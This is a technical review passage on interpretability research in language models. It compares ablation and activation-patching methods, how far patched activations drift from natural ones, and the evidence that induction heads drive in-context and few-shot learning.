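In optimal ablation, Li and Janson train the replacement value to minimise spoofing, the insertion of misleading information. The trained constant is

a* = arg minₐ E[L(M(x, a), M(x))].

Here M(x) is the intact model's output on prompt x, M(x, a) is its output with the component's activation fixed at a, and L is a loss that compares the two. E is the average over the task's prompts. In practice, a starts at the mean activation and is improved by gradient descent.

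No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can have a lower expected loss than the constant a*. For instance, resampling from random prompts inserts a different value each time, so its expected loss is an average over many constants, none of which does better than a*. The argument doesn't cover adding Gaussian noise, because the noisy activation still depends on the prompt. Li and Janson therefore call this method a partial ablation.

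They tested the method on circuits for the IOI and greater-than tasks in GPT-2 small, using a new search algorithm that trains a probability for keeping each edge. For IOI circuits with 1,000 edges, optimal ablation of everything outside the circuit gave a KL divergence 88 per cent lower than resampling from random IOI prompts, 62 per cent lower than mean ablation and 32 per cent lower than using matched corrupted prompts. Optimal ablation also gave the lowest divergence of the four methods on greater-than. The circuit comparison did not include zero ablation.

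The replacement value also changed how good the published circuits looked. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a divergence 29 per cent lower than the published circuit's on IOI and 42 per cent lower on greater-than. Under the other three methods, circuits with fewer edges than the published ones had divergences 84 to 85 per cent lower on IOI and 70 to 84 per cent lower on greater-than. Li and Janson argue that the published circuits probably contain the important components, and that spoofing made them look worse than they are.

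This argument is plausible, but the formula chooses a* to minimise loss, not distance from natural activations, so a* may be off-distribution too. A low divergence shows that a circuit can do the task when well-chosen constants replace the outputs of the rest of the model, but not that the circuit receives similar inputs in a normal run.

Optimal ablation also changed the results of causal tracing in GPT-2 XL. Li and Janson replaced the subject's token vectors with a trained constant instead of adding noise, then restored five attention layers at a time at the last token. The strongest window, layers 30 to 34, recovered 42.6 per cent of the lost probability, compared with a peak of 20.2 per cent under noise. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, average recovery fell from 7.0 per cent under noise to 1.7 per cent with the constant. They trained the constants to make restoration work as well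 as possible, which favours high peaks but doesn't explain why the weak effects shrank.

### Replacing neurons with their most common value

Pochinkov and colleagues proposed peak ablation, which sets each neuron to its most common activation. In the two-cluster example, that value would lie in one of the clusters instead of the empty space between them. But the method sets each neuron separately, so the combination of values may still be one that no input produces.

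They ablated randomly chosen attention neurons in three language models and the image classifier ViT. For resampling, they used activations recorded on random characters, random tokens or generated text for the language models, and on random pixels for ViT. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the best resampling variant in each case.

| Neurons ablated | Method | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | ViT | RoBERTa |
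|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 55.1 | 60.1 | 80.3 | 73.0 |
| 50% | Peak | 44.5 | 51.3 | 47.7 | 52.6 |
| 50% | Mean | 42.4 | 49.7 | 48.7 | 51.1 |
| 50% | Zero | 41.8 | 48.0 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| 50% | Resample | 29.9 | 27.0 | 39.3 | 24.8 |
| 90% | Peak | 12.8 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 6.4 |
| 90% | Mean | 12.6 | 10.8 | 0.2 | 10.5 |
| 90% | Zero | 11.1 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 11.2 |
| 90% | Resample | 7.4 | 7.4 | 0.4 | 7.6 |

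Peak ablation did the least damage in OPT and Mistral, but no method was best in every case. With 90 per cent of RoBERTa's neurons ablated, zero ablation gave the highest accuracy, while resampling from random tokens gave the lowest cross-entropy loss. Many of the gaps between peak, mean and zero ablation were no larger than the variation between the three random selections of neurons.

Resampling usually did the most damage, even though the model had produced the inserted activations. But those activations came from random or generated inputs, so the result is weak evidence about resampling from a matched prompt, which is what circuit researchers usually do.

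### Measuring the distance from natural activations

Grant and colleagues measured how far three common interventions move activations in Llama-based models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The first adds the difference between two classes' average activations. The second replaces an activation with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to represent each activation with a few features. The third is Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to patch.

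Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match those in another. For each altered activation, they found a natural one that the intervention was meant to imitate and used the distance between the two sets of natural activations as a baseline. The distances for all three interventions exceeded this baseline. They also measured how far a single activation lies from a flat surface fitted to its natural neighbours. They stress that divergence alone does not invalidate the methods or the conclusions drawn from them.

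### Harmless changes and hidden pathways

A divergence from the activations a model produces by itself is harmless for many purposes if it doesn't affect later computation. In the simplest case, the change lies in the nullspace of the next weight matrix. A change can also be harmless if later layers depend only on a coarse property of a value, such as its sign. If that value is 1 on some inputs and 5 on others, patching in 1 in place of 5 may create a combination of activations that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same.

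Other divergences activate dormant pathways, as in the dispute over MLP layer 8. Grant and colleagues call these hidden pathways and illustrate them with a small network that has four inputs and three hidden units:

- unit 1 = 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5
- unit 2 = x₂ − 0.5
- unit 3 = x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄

The network sets negative values to zero, adds up the three units, and outputs class A if the total is above zero. The patch adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each class B state.

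| State | x₁ to x₄ | Length | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1.41 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second case | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 1.41 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first case | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second case | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 1.41 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first case, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 1.32 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
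| B, second case, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 1.32 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of A | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 1.22 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both patched states are off-distribution, and the network assigns both to class A. In the first, the total comes entirely from unit 3, which no natural input activates, so the patch shows nothing about how the network normally recognises class A. In the second, it comes from unit 1, which the network also uses for real members of the class.

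Both patched states have a length of 1.32, within the natural range of 1 to 1.41, so checking the activation's length would not have revealed the problem. A unit responds to particular combinations of the numbers in an activation, not to its length. Unit 3 activates only when x₁ + x₂ exceeds x₃ + x₄, which never happens on natural inputs. The patch causes it by making x₄ negative.

Grant and colleagues suggest moving a patched state to the nearest point in the region spanned by the natural class A states. The patched state then no longer counts as class A, and they take this as confirmation that the effect came from divergence. But in this network, both patched states move to the average of the two natural class A states. That average is the only point on the line between them that scores zero, and both natural states score above zero. The check would therefore also reject the second patched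 state, even though its effect came through a unit that class A normally uses.

An intervention can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the network, a further input can push the answer towards a third class, C. This takes an input above 0.75 after the first patch, but above 1.25 from a natural state. A researcher who tested only inputs below 0.75 would see the expected answer every time. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing interventions in several contexts as well as reporting the divergence.

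### Training interventions to stay closer to natural states

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues added a second objective to DAS, the counterfactual latent loss. For each patched activation h, they need a natural target c with the values that the patched state is supposed to represent. The target can be an average over several suitable inputs. The added loss is

½‖h − c‖² − ½ cos(h, c),

where cos is the cosine between the two vectors. Adding a small amount of this loss to Boundless DAS lowered the earth mover's distance without reducing the accuracy of the interventions.

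They also tested a version that applies the loss only to the trained subspaces, using artificial data with ten classes. Training with this loss alone reduced the distance from 0.032 under ordinary DAS training to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99 per cent. The resulting subspaces also worked better on classes with a different spacing from those in training. Over 30 training runs, divergence explained 73 per cent of the variance in accuracy on the new classes. These runs included different training objectives, so the correlation doesn't separate the effect of divergence from other effects of the objective.

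The method reduces all divergence, harmless or not, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't guaranteed to remove hidden pathways. An averaged target can also be an activation the model never produces by itself. In the four-input network, the target for class A could be the class average, which the network does not classify as A.

Bao and colleagues (2026) used a different method, called CDAS. According to *Whose Effect Is It?*, they argued that training an intervention to maximise an answer's probability encourages overfitting. CDAS instead trains the patch to make the model's next-token probabilities match those from the run that supplied the patched values. It measures the mismatch with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero only if the two distributions are identical. This penalises patches that make the answer more probable than it was in the run that supplied the values,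 so it should discourage the excess effects of ordinary DAS.

But CDAS matches outputs, and an unnatural activation can produce a natural output. The mixture in the three-unit network does this, so an objective that only compared outputs would not penalize it.

### Testing whether unnatural states give wrong conclusions

Testing whether distance from natural activations identifies misleading results requires knowing which results are misleading. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) made sure they knew by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit responds only if the activation along some direction exceeds the highest value it reaches on any test prompt, so on those prompts only an intervention can activate the unit. The tasks were subject-verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris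 said that".

They called a success wrong-mechanism if the intervention produced the intended answer only when the planted units were on. To test whether these successes lay further from natural activations than genuine successes did, they scored each distance measure by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success above a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is chance.

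On the pronoun task, distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at identifying misleading successes, so these were usually closer to natural states than the genuine successes were. The score never exceeded 0.62 on either task. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can switch the answer through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger change. Rejecting the most distant states would then remove many valid results and keep many invalid ones.

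A better test limited every neuron downstream of the intervention to the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, then measured what fraction of the logit difference disappeared. The fraction was between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway drove individual neurons outside their usual range.

The test was much less reliable when the pathway spread its signal over 128 neurons and kept each one within its natural range, so that only the combination was unnatural. Scores then fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Comparing whole patterns of neurons with natural ones raised most of these scores to between 0.73 and 0.85, but Qwen stayed at chance on the pronoun task. The patched state (3, 3) in the two-cluster example is also unnatural only as a combination, since both of its numbers are common.

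Training makes the problem worse. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the pronoun task in models with the more visible planted pathways, 81 to 100 per cent of its successes depended mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers cut this share from at least 98.5 per cent to under 5 per cent. The success rate fell only from 94–98 per cent to 87–89 per cent, so DAS could find the model's own mechanism when the penalty discouraged it from using the planted pathways. But when they also barred DAS from the directions that carried the real signal, at least 92 per cent of its remaining successes still depended on planted pathways, even with the penalty.

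The planted pathways show what can go wrong but don't measure how often it does. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful standard interventions depended heavily on neurons outside their natural range. These interventions included adding up to five times the difference between class averages. An activation's distance from natural states also had little relation to how much the answer depended on such neurons. For these tasks, an off-distribution activation is therefore a weak reason to reject a result.

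The main exception was Qwen on subject-verb agreement. When Liu and Chen excluded the genuine DAS direction and the one along which activations varied most, 49 of 154 successes depended heavily on neurons outside their natural range. They call these successes only possible cases of a wrong mechanism, partly because later layers may compensate when a researcher restricts the neurons. The low rates elsewhere don't rule out misleading successes. In the models with planted pathways, the same check caught at least 80 per cent of misleading successes that drove single neurons out of range, but at most 2.6 per cent of those that depended on an unnatural combination of activations.

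## Induction heads under different ablations and measures

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in a text and A appears again, the head raises the logit of B. The IOI circuit includes several of these heads, but *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) made the much broader proposal that they account for most in-context learning, a language model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. The evidence that such heads exist is strong. The evidence that they work through a previous token head is good but incomplete, and their share of in-context learning depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

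### How two heads continue a pattern

Suppose a text mentions the name "Dursley", which the model splits into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". When the name appears again and the model has read the second "urs", it should predict "ley". In the pattern A B … A, "urs" is A and "ley" is B. The simplest version of the mechanism has four steps:

1. At the first "ley", a previous token head attends one position back and records in the residual stream that the preceding token was "urs".
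2. At the second "urs", an induction head in a later layer computes a query that matches the keys of positions where the preceding token was "urs".
3. The first "ley" is such a position, so the induction head attends to it.
4. The induction head copies "ley" to the current position and raises its logit.

The rule works for any A and B, even if the model never saw the pair in training. Applying it normally takes two layers, because the position of "ley" holds no information about the preceding token until a head in an earlier layer copies it there.

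Olsson and colleagues tested this requirement by training models in which each head blends neighbouring keys:

new key at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1).

Each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1, so a single head can match the preceding token without help. Ordinary one-layer models never developed much in-context learning. With blended keys, one-layer models did develop it, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. One-layer models therefore seem to need access to the preceding token to develop it, although the experiment doesn't show how an ordinary model gets that access.

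Olsson and colleagues also saw evidence in GPT-2 of a second route, in which an earlier head finds a previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, so that the induction head can attend to the position after that copy. This route was not available to the models they trained, whose design kept position information out of the residual stream.

### Finding the heads without ablation

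Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by what it does on a repeated sequence of random tokens. It must attend to the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token (prefix matching), and it must raise the logits of the tokens it attends to (copying). Random tokens rule out ordinary associations between words, so only the repetition makes the next token predictable.

They scored prefix matching by repeating 25 random tokens four times and averaging the attention a head gave to the right positions. One head in a 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.94. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) used a similar test on Llama-3-8B, where about 3 per cent of heads scored 0.3 or more and some reached 0.98. Tom Lieberum applied the 2022 definition to public GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models and also found likely induction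 heads.

In small models without MLP layers, researchers can also check for copying and prefix matching from the weights. Multiplying the matrices that a token passes through inside a head shows how attending to each token changes every logit. If the eigenvalues of the product are mostly positive, tokens tend to raise their own logits, which is copying. A similar calculation with the query and key matrices tests for prefix matching. In these models, the scores from the weights agreed well with those from random tokens.

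None of these checks requires a replacement value or a corrupted prompt, so they mostly avoid the choices that changed the results for other circuits. This makes it much easier to confirm that induction heads exist than to confirm their importance. The definition still needs a cut-off, because prefix matching scores vary continuously between heads.

Ablation adds evidence that models rely on induction heads to continue patterns. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) zero-ablated all the induction heads in three models predicting synthetic token sequences. Accuracy fell to chance in the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance, so it must have had another way to predict the sequences. Ablating the same number of other heads had little effect.

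A high score on random tokens doesn't show what a head does on ordinary text. Two of the induction heads that Olsson and colleagues examined in the 13-billion-parameter model also matched more abstract patterns. One attended to the matching words in a translation. The other was tested on lines such as "purple frog: 2", where the number depends on the categories of the two words. It gave about 65 per cent of its attention to earlier labels of the correct category.

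### Testing the simple mechanism with causal scrubbing

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced causal scrubbing in 2022 to test explanations of a model's behaviour. An explanation implies that resampling some activations from another input will not change the behaviour. Causal scrubbing resamples all of these activations and checks whether the behaviour stays the same.

The post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applied the method to a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and no MLP layers. Heads 1.5 and 1.6 were the induction heads, and 0.0 was the previous token head. The researchers measured the loss only after tokens where induction tends to help. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token. It was 0.160 in the intact model and 0.213 when both induction heads received an unrelated text. An explanation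 scores 100 per cent if it restores the loss to 0.160, and 0 per cent if the loss stays at 0.213.

Under the simple mechanism, the induction heads' queries and values should depend only on the token at the same position, and their keys only on what the previous token head copied. The table shows the percentage of the loss difference restored when each of these three inputs was restricted alone, and when all three were restricted together.

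| What the induction heads may use | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only what the simple mechanism needs | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| Also the other first-layer heads, with attention patterns from an unrelated text | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
| Also the true attention patterns of four first-layer heads | 98 | 97 | 97 | 91 |
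| Three of those heads treated as attending only to the current token, the fourth as in the third row | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |
| Also whether the previous token head is in a context where it behaves unusually | 97 | 94 | 97 | 89 |

The simple mechanism restored only 35 per cent. The first refinement helped because many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token and add a transformed copy of it to the stream, and the induction heads also read this copy. The second helped because the induction heads match more than one token. After "D" and "urs", for instance, an earlier "D" followed by "urs" is a better match than "urs" alone.

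The 91 per cent in the fourth row comes from letting four heads run normally, which explains little about what they do. The last two versions scored slightly lower but were more specific. For example, the last one accounts for the previous token head often attending elsewhere after "a" or "an" and after some quotation marks.

The result for the keys is the strongest evidence for the previous token head's role, since restricting them to what that head copied from the preceding token still restored 79 per cent. The total was low mostly because the simple mechanism is incomplete. This didn't surprise the researchers, and some of the 2022 paper's authors had guessed roughly the right numbers in advance.

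Adam Scherlis, also of Redwood, reported higher scores from another kind of intervention in a comment published with the 2022 paper. In tests on two-layer models, he and his colleagues replaced a head's attention scores with idealised ones instead of resampling its inputs. Making the previous token head attend exactly one position back recovered 99 per cent of the loss that ablating the head would have caused. For the induction head, attending to exact A B … A matches and to the first token recovered about 65 per cent, and also allowing matches on two tokens recovered another 10. These tests were less demanding than scrubbing every input because they did not change the contents that the heads copied.

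### The same explanation measured on every token

In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) retested the explanation in a model with the same architecture. They extended path patching, which Wang and colleagues had used to find the IOI circuit, to any set of paths from input to output. They again resampled the paths that should be unimportant if an explanation is correct, but they evaluated all tokens and averaged the absolute change in loss.

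Taking absolute values makes the test stricter. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.0 on each of two tokens, and removing the induction heads raises the losses to 3.0 and 2.6, an average increase of 0.8. Under a proposed explanation, the losses are 2.4 and 1.6. Their average is still 2.0, so the explanation recovers 100 per cent of the average loss increase. But each loss is off by 0.4, half the average increase, so the explanation recovers only 50 per cent when measured by absolute differences.

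| Explanation | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Simple mechanism | 28.2% |
| Also routes through all first-layer heads from the relevant tokens | 48.6% |
| Also matching on up to three recent tokens | 55.2% |
| Also copying without a match | 73.5% |

The first three rows are lower than the scrubbing results, but the measure and choice of tokens could explain this. Both studies found that the same two additions helped and that matching needed a three-token window.

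The last row includes a behaviour other than induction, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call parroting. They found that head 1.5 also raises the probability of earlier tokens that tend to recur, such as names, whether or not the current token matches anything. Their published losses imply that the three-token explanation accounted for about 76 per cent of the effect on tokens where induction helps, but only 46 per cent on tokens where copying any earlier token helps. The increase to 73.5 per cent therefore shows a more complete description of the head, not better evidence for the two-head mechanism. The 76 and 46 per cent figures must use a different baseline from the main results, because the same comparison gives 44 per cent for the whole dataset instead of 55.2.

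Both studies used resampling in a small model with no MLP layers, so they don't show how the explanation would score under zero or mean ablation. The IOI circuit and Pythia's copying circuits both include connections between previous token heads and induction heads, which is evidence for the mechanism in models with MLP layers. In larger models, researchers often identify induction heads only by their attention. Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge that this is a stand-in for checking the mechanism.

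### In-context learning as later-token loss

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower the average loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th, which shows how much the model benefits from the extra context. In almost all of their models, this difference rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 means that the model gives the later token about 1.5 times as much probability, on a logarithmic average. Induction heads formed in the same period, in models ranging in size from two layers to 13 billion parameters. More than three quarters of the final in-context learning developed during this period, but other mechanisms that combine heads from different layers might have formed then too.

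To test for a causal role, Olsson and colleagues zero-ablated one head at a time in models with up to six layers. They ran full ablations, in which every later component responds to the head's removal, but emphasised a second version. In that version, they first stored all the intact model's attention patterns, then set the head's output to zero and forced every head to reuse its stored pattern. Later heads could then copy different contents but had to attend to the same places.

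In a model without MLP layers, fixing the attention patterns makes the heads' contributions additive, apart from layer normalisation. The ablation then subtracts every term that passes through the missing head. But fixing the patterns hides the main contribution of a previous token head, which is to change where the induction head attends. If a researcher ablates the previous token head and keeps the stored patterns, the induction head still attends to "ley" and copies it, whereas a full ablation would disrupt that attention. For the same reason, fixed patterns would hide much of what the S-inhibition heads do in the IOI circuit.

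When ablations held attention patterns fixed, almost all the in-context learning in small attention-only models seemed to come from induction heads. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their larger models, so they rated their evidence for those models as weaker.

| Claim | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
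| They contribute most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

The grade is lower for models with MLP layers because the effects of the heads no longer simply add up.

The measure can also improve when the model gets worse. For example, if ablating a head raises the loss on the 50th token from 3.0 to 3.4 and on the 500th from 2.6 to 2.8, both predictions are worse, but the difference between the losses grows from 0.4 to 0.6. Olsson and colleagues saw this kind of increase for most heads that were not induction heads. They attributed this to the model having more to gain from context when it is worse at ordinary prediction.

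After the abrupt rise, the difference was also about the same in a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter one. Larger models predict better, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, and the measure compares only the 50th and 500th. It is therefore poorly suited to explaining abilities that improve with size.

### In-context learning as few-shot accuracy

Many researchers instead use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which the prompt gives several solved examples of a task and then a new question. Crosbie and Shutova measured accuracy on such prompts in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They mean-ablated the 1 or 3 per cent of heads with the highest prefix matching scores, using averages over ordinary English sentences. As a control, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

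Their abstract tasks used meaningless labels. For instance, "X H X H" had the label "Foo" because it repeats a pair of letters, and a random string had the label "Bar". They also kept the induction heads in place but blocked them from attending to tokens that had followed an earlier token similar to the current one. The table shows Llama-3-8B's accuracy in per cent with ten examples, where guessing would score 50.

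| Task | Intact | 1% induction heads ablated | 3% induction heads ablated | 3% with attention blocked | 3% random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition (X H X H) | 91.3 | 59.7 | 51.5 | 58.7 | 79.7 |
| Recursion (V D D D) | 91.5 | 67.9 | 52.9 | 58.9 | 84.6 |
| Centre-embedding (X B V B X) | 80.4 | 53.0 | 50.7 | 52.3 | 71.5 |
| Word categories (grape shark) | 99.4 | 96.2 | 69.4 | 82.2 | 98.3 |

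Ablating the induction heads reduced performance far more than ablating random heads. On the letter patterns, blocking the induction heads' attention caused 82 to 95 per cent of the drop caused by ablating 3 per cent of the heads, so the induction pattern itself seems to matter there. On the word categories, the figure was only 57 per cent, which suggests that the heads also contribute in another way. Crosbie and Shutova report that on ordinary language tasks, ablation brought few-shot performance close to the models' performance without examples.

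### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, questioned whether induction caused such drops. They compared induction heads with function-vector (FV) heads, whose outputs together represent the task the examples demonstrate. To find FV heads, they averaged each head's output over correct few-shot prompts for a task. They then ran the model on prompts with shuffled example answers, inserted the average, and measured how much this raised the model's score for the right answer.

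The twelve models had between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. In seven of them, the top 2 per cent of heads by induction score and the top 2 per cent by function vector (FV) score did not overlap. In the other five, the overlap was between 5 and 15 per cent. But the top heads on one measure typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other, so a researcher who ablates many induction heads will also remove heads that partly act as FV heads.

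Yin and Steinhardt mean-ablated between 1 and 20 per cent of the heads and tested accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples each. Ablating induction heads reduced accuracy more than ablating random heads, in agreement with Crosbie and Shutova, but ablating FV heads reduced it even more. They then repeated the test while leaving the top 2 per cent of heads of the other kind intact. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads then reduced accuracy about as little as ablating random heads, while ablating FV heads still reduced it greatly. The two kinds mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

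Yin and Steinhardt report that this conclusion also held when they replaced a head's output with zeros or with the output of another random head. But when they measured later-token loss instead, ablating induction heads had a larger effect than ablating FV heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as models grew. In the smallest models, ablating either kind had no larger effect than ablating random heads.

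That last result is hard to reconcile with the strong effects Olsson and colleagues found in their small models. Differences between the experiments include the architecture, the training data, the use of mean rather than zero ablation, and whether attention patterns stayed fixed. No one has varied these factors one at a time, so the cause is unclear.

The few-shot comparison also favours FV heads to some extent. Yin and Steinhardt chose these heads for their effect on few-shot answers, but chose induction heads for their attention on random tokens. They used different tasks to choose and test the FV heads, but a head that affects many few-shot tasks would still have an advantage. Protecting the heads that score highly on both measures doesn't show which of their two functions matters. Crosbie and Shutova's blocking experiment doesn't show this either, because attention from the end of the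 prompt to earlier answers could serve both functions.

Self-repair could also explain small drops after ablation, although Rushing and Nanda saw no sign of it for induction heads. The large drops don't show whether induction heads or FV heads contribute more to a task, because if the task needs both, ablating either kind could reduce accuracy to chance.

Good evidence therefore supports the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in small attention-only models, when that learning is measured by later-token loss. For few-shot learning in larger models, the evidence from natural-language tasks is mostly against the claim, although induction heads seem necessary for some abstract patterns.

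Induction heads may still matter for how models acquire few-shot learning. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, around the time few-shot accuracy began to rise. FV heads appeared at around step 16,000, and many had been induction heads earlier. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads may help models develop FV heads. To test this, researchers would have to remove induction heads during training and see whether FV heads still form, because ablating heads in a finished model can't show how FV heads developed.
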